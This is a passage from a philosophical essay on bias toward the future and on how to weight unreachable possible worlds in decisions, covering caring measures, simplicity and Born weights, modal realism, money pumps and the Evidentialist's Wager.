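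People who assume that a future harm might still be reduced can seem to give it less weight than a past harm, when they only expect it to be less bad. Suppose a bad event has a value of −10, but if it is still to come, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will halve the harm. The expected value of the future event is then −8.5, so someone who gives past and future harm the same weight will prefer the event to be in the future.

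Nobody has yet explained the bias that remained when people could affect the past. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* tested whether it comes from believing that time really passes, rather than events merely being earlier or later than one another. Participants gave more biased answers when they imagined a universe where time passes, but their actual beliefs about time did not have the predicted effect. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* finds indirect support for another possibility, that people feel less emotion and pay less attention when they imagine past events than future ones. If that is the cause, the low weight is misleading, since yesterday's pain was as bad as the same pain would be tomorrow.

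### Whether the bias leads to bad choices

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify caring about when things happen to us. Critics of this bias argue that it affects choices indirectly, so it may not be harmless even though nobody can act directly on a preference about the past.

*Bias Towards the Future* describes an argument that Tom Dougherty published in 2011. A patient will have either four hours of surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or three hours on Thursday, and the two schedules are equally likely. She is averse to risk, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to make the worst possibility less bad. Before Tuesday, a doctor offers her a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the first schedule and lengthens it by 31 on the other. On Wednesday, when she can't remember whether she has had surgery, the doctor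 offers a second pill that lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the first schedule and shortens it by 30 on the other.

| Total minutes of pain | Surgery on both days | Surgery on Thursday only |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 300 | 180 |
| First pill only | 271 | 211 |
| Both pills | 301 | 181 |

She takes the first pill because it reduces the worst possible total from 300 minutes of pain to 271. By Wednesday she counts only the pain to come, which is either 31 or 211 minutes. She then takes the second pill because it changes these figures to 61 and 181, lowering the worse one without changing the average. On either schedule, she ends up with one more minute of pain than if she had taken neither pill, for no benefit.

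Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan rely on regret instead of risk. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), they argue that people who think it irrational to prefer pleasures sooner and pains later should also reject bias toward the future. Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, discusses their example of Jack, who wins a restaurant meal and can have it on any night in the next week. If he goes on Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish the meal were still to come and will regret his choice. He can avoid this only by choosing the last night. If it is reasonable to avoid an option you know you will regret, Jack can reasonably put off the meal for as long as possible, and he may never eat it if the offer never expires.

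Both arguments rely on a second attitude, and a defender of the bias can blame that attitude instead of the bias. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, tries to argue against the bias without a second attitude. His character Victoria treats five past minutes of pleasure as equal to one future minute. She goes to a restaurant where guests pay whatever the meal is worth to them. She expects 50 minutes of pleasure, values each minute at a dollar, and takes out $50. After the meal, she counts the 50 minutes as only 10 and leaves $10. Dougherty thinks she is irrational to be willing to pay one amount before the meal and another after it.

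His general argument goes as follows:

1. If a minute of pleasure is worth a dollar to Victoria when it is in the future, it should be worth a dollar to her when it is in the past.
2. She should therefore be indifferent between the dollar and the future minute, and also between the dollar and the past minute.
3. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between the future minute and the past one.
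4. Bias toward the future is a preference for the future minute, so it is irrational.

A defender of the bias can reject the first step and say that a meal still to come is worth more. Dougherty admits that someone may reasonably be more confident in the bias than in his premises, but thinks his argument should still reduce that confidence.

### Kauppinen's principle

Kauppinen accepts that the bias is irrational in these cases, but not in all cases. He proposes a principle called Only Action Fixes Utility. If you act on the value you give something, you must keep giving it that value whenever it bears on what you do or feel, unless you learn something new about it. If you never act on the value, you may change it as time passes, at least for pleasures and pains.

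Jack acts on the value of the meal when he schedules it, so he must still give it that value on Tuesday and has nothing to regret. The principle also resolves the pill case. The patient counted Tuesday's pain in full when she took the first pill to reduce her worst total, so she must still count it in full on Wednesday. The other pill would then raise her worst total from 271 minutes to 301, so she would refuse it.

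Kauppinen adapts another of Dougherty's cases to a soup kitchen. Tom thinks he should give up five units of welfare for other people this week. Each hour of volunteering takes one unit from him, so he signs up for five hours. But he gives past hours a fifth of the weight of future ones, so at the end of his shift he thinks he has given up only one unit, and he stays for another four hours. His nine hours then count as 1.8 units, so he thinks he owes 3.2 more. He would need 25 past hours to make up five units, but each extra shift covers only a fifth of the hours remaining, so he never reaches 25.

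Kauppinen's principle lets Tom go home after five hours, because he acted on the view that each hour counts as one unit. This seems right. But suppose that Tom's employer had sent him to the soup kitchen for those five hours without giving him a choice, and that Tom counts any unpleasant work that helps others towards what he owes. Only afterwards does he ask whether he has done enough. He never acted on a value for those hours, so he may count all five together as one unit. He then stays for four more hours, which count in full because he chose them, and stops after nine. The principle has ended the loop, but Tom may owe four more hours than if he had signed up himself, although the work was just as unpleasant. Dougherty could fairly say that the original mistake is still there.

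Kauppinen's other case is a version of Parfit's operations in which the patient chooses. On Monday, you choose between a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a two-hour operation on Thursday, and you pick Thursday. If you give past pain a fifth of its weight, then on Wednesday the four hours you avoided would count as 0.8 hours and the two still to come count as 2, so you wish you had picked Tuesday. By Friday both dates are past, so the four hours would count as 0.8 and the two hours count as 0.4, and you are glad you picked Thursday.

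Kauppinen thinks you might feel a twinge of disappointment on Wednesday but should stand by your choice. If the hospital had chosen for you, it would be reasonable to feel relieved that a four-hour operation was already over. Relief would also be reasonable if you had picked Thursday and then learned that, because of a clerical error, the surgeons had already operated.

One objection is that this makes too much depend on who chose. If your mother picked Thursday for you, you may wish she had picked Tuesday, but if you discover that you picked it yourself, you may not. Kauppinen answers that people should own their choices. A sergeant can tell a soldier who complains about hauling missiles that he didn't have to sign up. Having made the choice yourself is a good reason not to regret it, but it doesn't affect how much the operation hurts. Kauppinen also says that people's intuitions are neutral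 between past and future when they actively choose, but the Predictors experiment counts against this.

His defence of the remaining bias doesn't extend easily to other people's suffering. He compares the bias to preferring chocolate ice cream to peppermint, which needs no further reason, but few people would treat the weight of a medieval famine as a matter of taste. The evidence about how people weigh other people's experiences is mixed. In the 2021 study of time biases, people asked for 60 per cent more compensation for boring work in the future than for the same work in the past, but recommended equal amounts for a stranger's past and future work. In another experiment, most people showed the usual bias on behalf of someone whose name, job and tastes they knew.

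### What the fact would weigh if someone could change it

To check a low weight, a person can ask what weight the fact would get if she could change it:

1. Write down the present weight as a rate of exchange, such as ten deaths in one place for one death in another.
2. Imagine being able to change the fact, but keep its size, its certainty and everyone's memories of it the same. This won't work if the fact includes the lack of control, as "nobody could have saved them" does. Such facts raise the same difficulty as Broome's preferences between alternatives that no one could choose between.
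3. Ask which choice would be better, and separately what you would do. In the Predictors experiment, these questions produced different answers when the stakes were unequal.
4. If the weight changes, find out why.

| Reason for the change | What to do |
|---|---|
| The fact seemed unimportant only because nobody could act on it | Use the new weight |
| You expect that you could make the outcome less bad | Keep the old weight and change the value of the outcome |
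| You would be responsible for what happened | Record this as a reason about your conduct, and keep the old weight |
| You were thinking of how unpleasant the memory would be | Count the memory as a separate harm |

Suppose an aid official has spent years unable to reach a blockaded province, and now gives a death there a tenth of the weight of a death elsewhere. She has to choose between supplies that will save 30 people elsewhere and peace talks with a one-in-five chance of opening the province and saving 200. The talks would save 40 people on average, but her weighting reduces that to 4, so she sends the supplies. If she asked herself how much deaths in the province would matter with the roads open, she would say as much as deaths anywhere else. The low weight counts her limited control a second time, because the one-in-five chance already accounts for it.

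The check can miss the influence of control. If evolution gave people a fixed indifference to the past because they couldn't change it, they will still give it little weight when they imagine being able to change it, just as grass would still taste bad to someone who learned that it was nutritious. Someone who gives a fact the same low weight after imagining control over it should therefore try to give a reason for that weight that would still make sense if she could influence the fact.

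## Choosing weights for worlds that cannot be reached

A reason like that is hard to find when the fact is a whole possible world. The aid official could count deaths in the province the way she counts deaths anywhere else, but someone comparing our world with one where the moon is made of cheese has no such standard. To compare options, they must multiply the value of what happens in each world by a number, its moral weight, and it is unclear what would make one number better than another.

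### Four readings of the weights

An expected-utility calculation already multiplies the value of each possible world by a number, usually called its probability. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, asks what that number means before anyone has observed anything. He considers four answers and finds something arbitrary in each.

| Which worlds are real | What the weight measures | What seems arbitrary |
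|---|---|---|
| Only one | How likely each world is to be the real one | Which world is real, and why it has life in it when most possible worlds do not |
| All of them | How likely I am to be in each | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour one world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All of them, to different degrees | How real each world is | Which worlds are more real |
| All of them | How much I care about each | Which worlds I care about more |

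Another problem with the first and third readings is that we know nothing about the process that made one world real, or gave each world its share of reality. We would need to know about that process to choose the weights well.

Dai also sees a more general difficulty. Weights assigned before any observation should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. If the weights favour worlds that are easy to describe in a certain programming language, for example, anyone who inspected them could work out which language it was and ask why it deserved special treatment. If the answer is that evolution built useful expectations into our genes, the same question arises again, because evolution would then have worked like a learner who started with some earlier set of weights.

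Dai leans towards the fourth reading because arbitrariness is least of a problem there. People may be allowed to have arbitrary values, even if they aren't allowed to have arbitrary beliefs. He admits that this reading can also be seen as just adding another hard problem to the many we already face in deciding what to value.

On the fourth reading, the weights form a caring measure, meaning they represent how much you care about each world. This reading also suits updateless decision theory. In counterfactual mugging, seeing the coin land tails tells you that you are not in the heads world, but it needn't change how much you care about what happens there. If you still care equally about both worlds, you have a reason to pay the $100.

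### Caring only about pleasant worlds

A reader objected in the comments that if nothing makes one set of weights correct, he might as well care only about worlds where everything works out for him. He argued that this "wishful thinking" set of weights would be much more pleasant than the scientific preference for simple laws, which allows horrible things to happen to him, including being killed.

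Dai replied that people don't choose their weights for comfort, just as they don't decide to place infinite value on everything to feel more satisfied. They already care about worlds that go badly and want to make them better. He then asked whether a reader who saw conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real would put all their money into lottery tickets. A reader who would carry on much as before already cares more about simple worlds.

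Suppose a ticket costs $1 and wins $1,000,000 in one of ten million otherwise similar worlds. Someone who cares equally about those worlds values the ticket at 10 cents and doesn't buy it. Someone who gives half her weight to the winning world values it at $500,000, so she buys it and loses a dollar in every other world.

Wishful weights can also leave a person with no basis for choosing. If a world turns out perfectly whatever she does, all her options have the same value there, so that world gives her no reason to prefer one over another. If she cares only about such worlds, she has no reason to look before crossing the road.

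Neither point proves that the wishful thinker is wrong. Dai's question about lottery tickets shows what most people already care about, but a person who cared only about lucky worlds would buy the tickets and have no regrets about the other worlds. On the fourth reading, as Dai says, choosing the initial weights is a task for moral philosophy, just as choosing what counts as a good outcome is. Any criticism of the wishful thinker must therefore be a moral one, for instance that she is ignoring people she could help.

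### Equal weights

The simplest rule gives every world the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If there are ten worlds, each gets 0.1. If there are infinitely many separate worlds, no equal weight works. At one billionth each, the total reaches 1 after a billion worlds and keeps growing without limit. Any other positive weight also gives an unlimited total, and a weight of 0 gives a total of 0.

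Equal weights can work when worlds vary continuously. Suppose they differ only in a physical constant that can take any value from 0 to 1. Each exact value gets a weight of 0, but the range from 0.2 to 0.3 gets 0.1. But physicists could just as well describe the worlds by the square of the constant. The same range then runs from 0.04 to 0.09 and gets only 0.05.

Another way to save the rule is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) describes a proposal by Toby Ord to use them. With these numbers, the sum of infinitely many twos is twice the sum of infinitely many ones. Each world could then have a weight of 1/*N*, where *N* is infinite, and the weights would add up to 1. But specifying some hyperreals requires choosing an "ultrafilter", a rule about which infinite sets count as large, and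 nothing determines which one to choose.

Suppose the worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and people are happy in world 1, worlds 4 to 7, worlds 16 to 31, and onward in the same pattern. People are happy in 21 of the first 31 worlds, or about two-thirds, but in only 21 of the first 63, or one-third. The proportion swings between about two-thirds and one-third forever. One ultrafilter gives the happy worlds a total weight of about two-thirds, and another gives them about one-third. Numbering the worlds in a different order can also change that weight.

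Treating infinitely many people alike may be just as hard. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals, we must care about some of them more than others. This would explain why no one has found a fully impartial set of weights. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* argues that impossibility results force us to give up some ethical principles that seem plausible in finite cases.

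### Simplicity weights

If equal weights are impossible, some worlds must count for less than others. When the weights add up to 1, at most 1,000 worlds can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and at most a million can have a weight of a millionth or more. If the worlds are listed in order of description length, then for any positive weight, however small, every world beyond some length must fall below it. Any workable set of weights therefore eventually favours short descriptions, but the first trillion worlds on the list could still have their weights in any order.

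The usual rule weights each world by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it, halving the weight for every extra bit. This kind of weighting comes from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

If every string of bits counts as a program, halving the weight for each extra bit makes the total infinite. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so if each has a weight of 1/2ⁿ, the programs of each length have a total weight of 1. *Probabilities are not the right concept* avoids this by making the weights fall slightly faster. For example, if we also divide each weight by *n*², the totals for successive lengths are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. Alternatively, halving alone is enough if we count only programs that mark their own endings, so that no program is the beginning of another.

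*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives one argument for the rule. The argument assumes only that our world is the output of a program and that we know so little about the program that we should treat its code as random. Shorter programs are then more likely, because a larger share of random strings begin with them.

This argument is about which world is ours, and it gives us no obvious reason to care less about the inhabitants of complicated worlds. If it takes 1,000 extra bits to describe a world, a hungry child there gets a weight 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than a hungry child in ours, though she is just as hungry. The rule also gives no weight to worlds that no program could generate. *Probabilities are not the right concept* mentions an example of Dai's in which trustworthy aliens tell us they have a device that can work out whether any given program will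 ever stop. No computer program can do this, so simplicity weights imply that the aliens are certainly wrong.

The most serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language. Suppose two programming languages need these numbers of bits to describe worlds A and B:

| | World A | World B | Weight of A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 100 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
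| Second language | 120 bits | 110 bits | 1 to 1,024 |

World A's description is 20 bits longer in the second language, which reduces its weight relative to B by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Suppose a policy would do 1 unit of good in A and 50 units of harm in B. With B's weight set to 1, the policy's value under the first language is 1,024 − 50, or 974. With A's weight set to 1, its value under the second is 1 − 51,200, or −51,199. The choice of language therefore determines whether the policy is worth adopting.

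Defenders of simplicity weights point out that switching languages changes the weights only by a limited factor, which enough evidence will outweigh. For example, 20 independent observations, each twice as likely on the true hypothesis as on its rival, cancel a bias of a million to one. *Probabilities are not the right concept* objects that we have only so much evidence. In some contrived language, the program for "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room" is very short, and we want to be able to say, before we open the door, that Bigfoot is unlikely to be there.

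The defence is weaker still for worlds that nobody can reach. We can use evidence to learn which world we live in, but not to correct the weight we give to a world we already know is not ours, so if we chose the wrong language, we will never find out. We could restrict ourselves to languages that seem natural, but they might seem natural only because of how human brains work.

### Weights from physics

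The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, provides candidate weights for one kind of unreachable world. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Each branch has a number called an amplitude. The candidate weight is the square of the amplitude's size, which physicists normally treat as the probability of that outcome under the Born rule. Large-scale branches have almost no effect on one another after they separate, so people in one can't help people in another.

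If every outcome happens, it is hard to see what the probabilities could be probabilities of. Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, considers Alice, who is about to measure whether an atom's spin is up or down. Alice knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another "down". Greaves argues that Alice therefore has nothing to be uncertain about, and should fully expect to see each result, though no one will see both. On this view, the weights measure how much she should care about each successor.

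Suppose you can sign a form before a measurement like Alice's. If you sign, your "up" successor will have to eat olives, which you hate, and your "down" successor will get chocolate. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. Let the olives be worth −1 and the chocolate 1. If the "down" branch has a weight of 0.8 and the "up" branch 0.2, signing is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. You should therefore sign, because you care four times as much about the successor who gets chocolate as about the one who gets olives. The reason is not that you will probably get chocolate, since both successors are certain to exist.

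Greaves rejects caring equally about every branch, though it may seem fairer, because there is no fact about how many branches there are. The boundaries between them are only approximate, physicists can divide them more or less finely, and quantities such as position vary continuously. "Down" might occupy one branch out of two on one count, which makes signing worth 0, and three out of ten on another, which makes it worth −0.4. The total weight of "down" stays at 0.8 however we count.

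The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to prove that any rational person must use the Born weights. Greaves thinks the proof assumes too much, because it requires people not to care which of two methods they use to measure the same thing. The methods may produce different patterns of branches, and someone might care about that. She prefers to accept the rule as basic, and thinks we can defend it in much the same way as self-interest. If personal survival is only a matter of having future stages with the right links to your present self, you can ask why you should care about those stages, and perhaps all we can say is that caring about them is what self-interest is. She adds that every general alternative to the Born weights she knows of fails.

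Price (2006), in *Probability in the Everett World*, imagines someone called Heretic, who applies the Born rule to a systematically altered version of the quantum state. Where the usual weights for "up" and "down" are 1/2 each, hers might be 1/3 and 2/3, so she would rather bet on "down". If only one outcome of each measurement happened, we could show her that "down" comes up about half the time. But in the many-worlds picture, every sequence of results happens in some branch, including sequences in which "down" comes up two times in three. To call those branches unrepresentative, we would have to assume the weights that Heretic rejects. Price concludes that accepting the Born rule as basic doesn't help, because nobody has explained what would make it correct.

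He also doubts that experiments could support one set of weights over another. Suppose a physicist wants to know whether a quantum coin gives heads a weight of 0.5 or 0.9. The physicist sees heads and infers that tails happened in another branch. Both hypotheses imply that both results occur, so the physicist learns nothing about the weights, however often the test is repeated. Greaves argues that someone who cares about branches in proportion to their weights should treat experimental results in the ordinary way. Price answers that her argument relies on how such a person would bet, and so assumes that the person already has weights to bet with.

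Greaves has a fair reply to part of this, citing the philosopher David Papineau's observation that no one has shown why ordinary chances should guide our choices either. Even in a single world, frequencies match chances only with high probability, since a fair coin could land heads 100 times in a row. But in a single world, a person who bets on the wrong outcome loses. In the many-worlds picture, both Heretic and her critics win in some branches and lose in others, which makes it harder to say what Heretic has got wrong.

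Even if Greaves is right, her rule covers only how Alice should treat her own future successors, whose lives Alice's choices will affect. The people in a branch that split off last year are not her future selves, so she needs a different reason to care about them. Quantum mechanics also assigns no amplitude to a world with entirely different laws, such as one where magic works.

### If every possible world is real

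Price finds another problem in Wallace's case for the Born weights. Wallace assumes that a rational person is indifferent between two options that lead to the same overall state of all the branches. But winning and losing a bet are both parts of the same overall state. Price argues that this assumption would therefore make people indifferent between them, so there would be no point in betting.

A similar worry arises about possible worlds in general. David Lewis believed that every way a world could be is a way that some world really is, a view called modal realism. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Adams asked what would be wrong with causing evils if modal realism were true, since they would happen in another world anyway. We can set out the argument as follows:

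1. Every possible world is real.
2. The total amount of good and bad across all worlds is therefore the same whatever anyone does.
3. An act matters morally only if it changes that total.
4. Nothing anyone does matters morally.

Mark Heller revived the argument in 2003 with the example of a drowning child. The same worlds exist whether or not you rescue her, including one where a child just like her drowns while someone just like you looks on, and another where someone rescues such a child. It is therefore hard to see what you achieve by rescuing her.

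Replying in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis agreed that the total was fixed but rejected the third step. He thought we want ourselves and the people around us to live well, not the sum over all worlds to be large. A person can still cause suffering, even though other suffering exists in worlds he can't affect. The argument is a problem only for a utilitarian who counts every world, and Lewis thought an ethics of our own world was universal enough.

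In effect, Lewis gives our own world a weight of 1 and all others 0 when we decide how to act. Heller's example makes this look like favouritism, since the child in the other world suffers just as much. Lewis can reply that we aren't neglecting her because we can do nothing for her, but that doesn't explain why her suffering should count for nothing. By the check for low weights, if someone who could reach the other world would care about the child, the zero reflects only a lack of control.

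Changing the weights would not by itself defeat the argument, because if the contents of every world are fixed, any fixed weights give a fixed total. A better reply uses the logical standard of control. In the example with two programs, *world* was always going to return 10, but it did so because of what *agent* decided. Likewise, the total value of all worlds could be fixed and still depend on your decision, if everyone who decides exactly as you do reaches the same answer.

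Whether this works depends on which worlds are real. Lewis's worlds include people who are exactly like you until the moment of choice and then do the opposite, so your decision doesn't determine what they do. But a fixed program, run correctly, gives the same answer to the same question in every world. If you are the computation rather than a particular body, as the logical standard requires, your decision determines what happens to every child whose rescue depends on that computation.

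### Matolcsi's allocation of care

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi takes a more practical approach. He uses probabilities for ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain, but refuses to give one for questions such as whether we live in a simulation. Instead, he asks what bet someone is offering or what action they have to decide on.

Money is a poor stake even for some ordinary bets. Ten dollars may be worth very little during hyperinflation, so a person's bets on hyperinflation depend both on how likely she thinks it is and on how much money would matter to her if it happened. *Probabilities are not the right concept* suggests a different prize, a happy planet that appears far away and has no connection with Earth. If she would be equally pleased to have the planet appear in the event of hyperinflation or with a random chance of 10 per cent, her probability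 of hyperinflation is 10 per cent. But this prize doesn't work for the question about simulations, because it matters whether the planet appears inside the simulation or outside it.

The last essay in the sequence, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (Matolcsi, 2026), explains how to make decisions without such probabilities. Matolcsi accepts a caring measure but rejects pure simplicity weights, partly because people could manipulate them. A program that picks out a moment in a vast universe has to specify the moment's location, and "the civilisation with the biggest obelisk" is a short description. If simple descriptions made moments count for more, civilisations would have a reason to compete to build the biggest obelisk. Matolcsi says he doesn't care about such tricks.

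He calls his alternative Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. He divides his concern among many ways of weighting worlds and moments, and limits how much each can contribute. One weighting might cover all of space and time, with later moments counting slightly less. If he gives it 2 per cent of his concern, filling the whole universe with joy would contribute the full 2 per cent. An action that raised the joyful share of the weighted total from 0.002 to 0.003 would add 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. Learning that there are 100 times as many stars would not increase the 2 per cent. The limit also stops far-fetched stories of infinite rewards from dominating a decision, since a story with a weight of 1 in 20,000 can never count for more than that.

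Matolcsi gives only about 0.1 per cent of his concern to weightings based on mathematical simplicity. He finds them about as appealing as weighting worlds by how dramatic they are, with half the weight going to the most dramatic world, a quarter to the next and so on. He argues that even this weighting would hardly lead to strange behaviour, because his decisions depend on how much he can influence each kind of world.

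Let *x* be the share of his concern that goes to simple worlds. We seem to live in one, so he can influence it directly. He could influence the dramatic worlds only if some odd story were true, for instance that a deity in one of them is watching how people behave in a simple world. He gives such stories a weight of *x*, because the deity would have to take a special interest in simplicity, and divides that by 4 because the stories are contrived. His influence is therefore *x* through simple worlds and (1 − *x*) × *x*/4 through dramatic ones. Dividing both by *x* gives a ratio of 1 to (1 − *x*)/4, so with *x* at 0.001, about 80 per cent of his influence is on simple worlds. He later raises this to about 99 per cent, partly because nobody knows what the deity would want.

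The result depends on using the same *x* for two numbers, and a reader asked why they should be related. Matolcsi answered that both reflect how odd it is to give special value to simple physics. But if the right weight for the stories were 0.01 instead of 0.001, about 71 per cent of his influence would be on the other worlds, before any later adjustments.

Matolcsi applies the same method to a puzzle about two theories of physics that seem equally plausible. Both imply a million worlds. On theory A all of them can support life, and on theory B only one can, though the theory doesn't predict which. A common way of reasoning is to give more credence to theories with more observers, which makes A about a million times as likely as B. He thinks this is far too confident. In one version of his answer, the inhabited worlds of both theories together get a relative weight of 0.5, and the inhabited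 worlds of each theory on its own get 0.05. Nearly all the worlds in the combined group belong to A, so B accounts for 0.05 out of 0.6, or 8.3 per cent. If he had given each theory on its own 0.2, B's share would have been 0.2 out of 0.9, or 22 per cent.

Matolcsi admits that his numbers are made up, and worries that he could keep adjusting the weights until he got the answer he wanted. He would like to see whether other people applying the method to new puzzles would reach the same conclusions.

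Some of his weightings average over all inhabited worlds, so adding happy people to our galaxy improves the average even if terrible suffering continues elsewhere. He is uncomfortable that this would give someone who cares only about reducing suffering a reason to create happy people, although doing so would not help anyone who suffers. Like the average view in population ethics, these weightings make the value of new lives depend on people they will never affect.

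### What the rules settle

| Rule | What it settles | What it leaves to taste |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Comparisons within any finite list of worlds | How to divide possibilities into worlds, and how to treat infinite lists |
| Simplicity weights | The weight of every world a program could generate, once we choose a language | The language, and whether complexity should make people count for less |
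| Born weights | How to compare the branches that follow a quantum measurement | Whether to care in proportion to them, and how to treat worlds outside quantum mechanics |
| Our own world only | All other worlds get 0 | Why sharing a world should matter so much |
| Matolcsi's allocation of care | No single way of weighting worlds can dominate | Nearly all the numbers |

Most decisions don't require any of these rules. If a choice doesn't affect another world, and value is separable, that world's contribution cancels whatever its weight. A rule is needed when someone accepts the logical standard and her decision determines something in another world, as in counterfactual mugging. If the tails world has a weight of 1 and the heads world a weight of *w*, paying $100 is better when 10,000*w* is more than 100, which means *w* is more than 0.01. Someone who counts only her own world gives heads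 a weight of 0 and keeps her money. Under simplicity weights, two worlds that differ only in how a coin landed usually have descriptions of similar length, so *w* is close to 1 and she pays.

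## Finding decisions that rest on arbitrary weights

In counterfactual mugging, the weight a player gives to a world she knows is not actual determines whether she pays $100. Most such weights never affect a decision, so someone who picked one arbitrarily may go years without seeing a sign of a mistake. They need to know when they can safely ignore the weight and how to notice when they no longer can.

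### When an arbitrary weight is harmless

The weight of another world is harmless in a decision if three conditions hold:

1. The world is out of reach on every standard of control to which the person gives any credence.
2. Its value cancels, because it is a separate part of the total and has the same probability under every option.
3. The person's rule for choosing under uncertainty ignores a background that cancels in this way.

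Someone who maximises expected value meets the third condition, but some weaker rules do not. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, who has two options that offer years of happy life. Intuitively, he may take either. But if a box will also give him a random amount of further happy or unhappy life whatever he chooses, the second option stochastically dominates the first, and he ought to take the second.

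A weight can have the same effect, because it stretches or shrinks the uncertainty about a distant world. The working-paper version of *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) compares a sure gain *v* with a probability *ε* of an enormous prize. The gamble dominates if the background follows a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails) whose scale, or width, is at least *v*/*ε*. For a sure gain of 10 and a one-in-a-million chance of the prize, that threshold is 10 million. Suppose neither option affects a distant world, and that world's value has a scale of 1,000 before weighting. A weight of 10,000 is then enough to settle the choice in favour of the gamble, while a weight of 1 leaves it open.

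### Finding the threshold

The first condition can fail because an outcome is very unlikely. Suppose a donor can fund a local project that will certainly do 10 units of good, or another that has a one-in-a-million chance of doing 100 units of good in a distant world and will otherwise do nothing. If her own world has a weight of 1 and the distant world a weight of *w*, the second project is worth 0.000001 × 100 × *w*, or 0.0001*w*.

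| Weight of the distant world | Value of the distant project | Better project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | Local |
| 100,000 | 10 | Equal |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Distant |

When the donor could not affect the distant world, she could have used any of these weights and made the same choice. Now that she can affect it, changing the weight from 1 to a million reverses her choice.

The threshold in a case like this is the value of the local option divided by the product of the distant option's probability and its unweighted value. The result is only as reliable as the probability estimate. If the chance of success were one in a thousand, the threshold would fall to 100, and if it were one in a billion, the threshold would rise to 100 million.

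The donor can then compare the threshold with the weights she is prepared to defend. If she thinks that a unit of good elsewhere can't count for more than a unit here, *w* is at most 1 and the local project is clearly better. If she uses simplicity weights, *w* has no such limit. A world whose description is 17 bits shorter than ours gets 2¹⁷ (131,072) times the weight. Changing the programming language used for the descriptions could produce that 17-bit difference.

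Her report should give the threshold as well as the choice. She might write, "The distant project is better only if a unit of good there counts more than 100,000 times as much as a unit here, assuming the project has a one-in-a-million chance of producing 100 units. We think a unit there counts no more than a unit here, so we chose the local project." A reader who disagrees about the weight can then see whether the disagreement affects the decision.

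A weight can also decide a choice that involves no long odds. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagines two universes with identical histories until an experiment, which will come out "a" in the first and "b" in the second. The first has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Before the experiment, you can bet $10 at even odds on "a". You will make the same choice in both universes, so the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or $8. The bet has a positive value only if the first universe's weight is above 0.5. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it would be worth −$2.

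### Weights that contradict one another

Suppose someone counts world A twice as much as world B, B twice as much as C, and C the same as A. The first two comparisons imply that A counts four times as much as C, which contradicts the third. People who compare worlds two at a time can easily end up with inconsistent weights like these. Multiplying the ratios of A to B, B to C and C to A reveals the inconsistency, because consistent weights always give 1 and these give 2 × 2 × 1 = 4.

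The contradiction does her no harm while no one can exchange benefits between the worlds. Once trades are possible, someone can take her through a cycle of trades that leaves her with less than she started with. Suppose she is about to provide 400 units of good in C, and a trader makes her three offers.

| She gives up | She gets | The least she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 400 in C | 210 in B | 200 in B |
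| 210 in B | 110 in A | 105 in A |
| 110 in A | 115 in C | 110 in C |

She thinks each trade is an improvement, but C ends up with 115 units instead of 400, and A and B have gained nothing.

Philosophers call this kind of scheme a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates the standard version with lumps of sugar in a cup. You prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. You start with one lump, swap it for three, swap the three for two, and then pay a little to get back to one.

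In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) challenge the idea that she could avoid the loss by looking ahead and refusing the first trade. Foresight can fail if, for example, the trader first offers 90 units in A. If she declines, he offers 100 in B, and if she declines again, she may choose between 100 in A and 110 in C.

She can see that at the last step she would choose the 110 in C, because she counts C the same as A. So at the second step her choice would be between 100 in B and 110 in C, and she would take B. At the first step, then, she is really choosing between 90 in A and 100 in B, and she takes the 90. She could have had 100 in A by declining twice.

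Giving each world a single number prevents these losses, because the ratios between fixed numbers are always consistent. But the numbers may still be arbitrary. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 for the three worlds protect against traders just as well as weights of 1, 2 and 4, yet the two sets can lead to opposite choices.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

A distant world can enter a decision through a person's small credence that a wider standard of control is correct, as well as through a small chance that a project succeeds. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that even slight credence in evidential decision theory should usually determine what an altruistic person does.

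Their main example is Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease instead of money. Box A contains one dose. Box B contains ten doses if a 99 per cent reliable predictor expected you to take only B, and none otherwise.

1. On evidential decision theory, taking only B is worth 0.99 × 10, or 9.9 lives, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.1. One box is better by 8.8 lives.
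2. On causal decision theory, taking both is better by 1 life.
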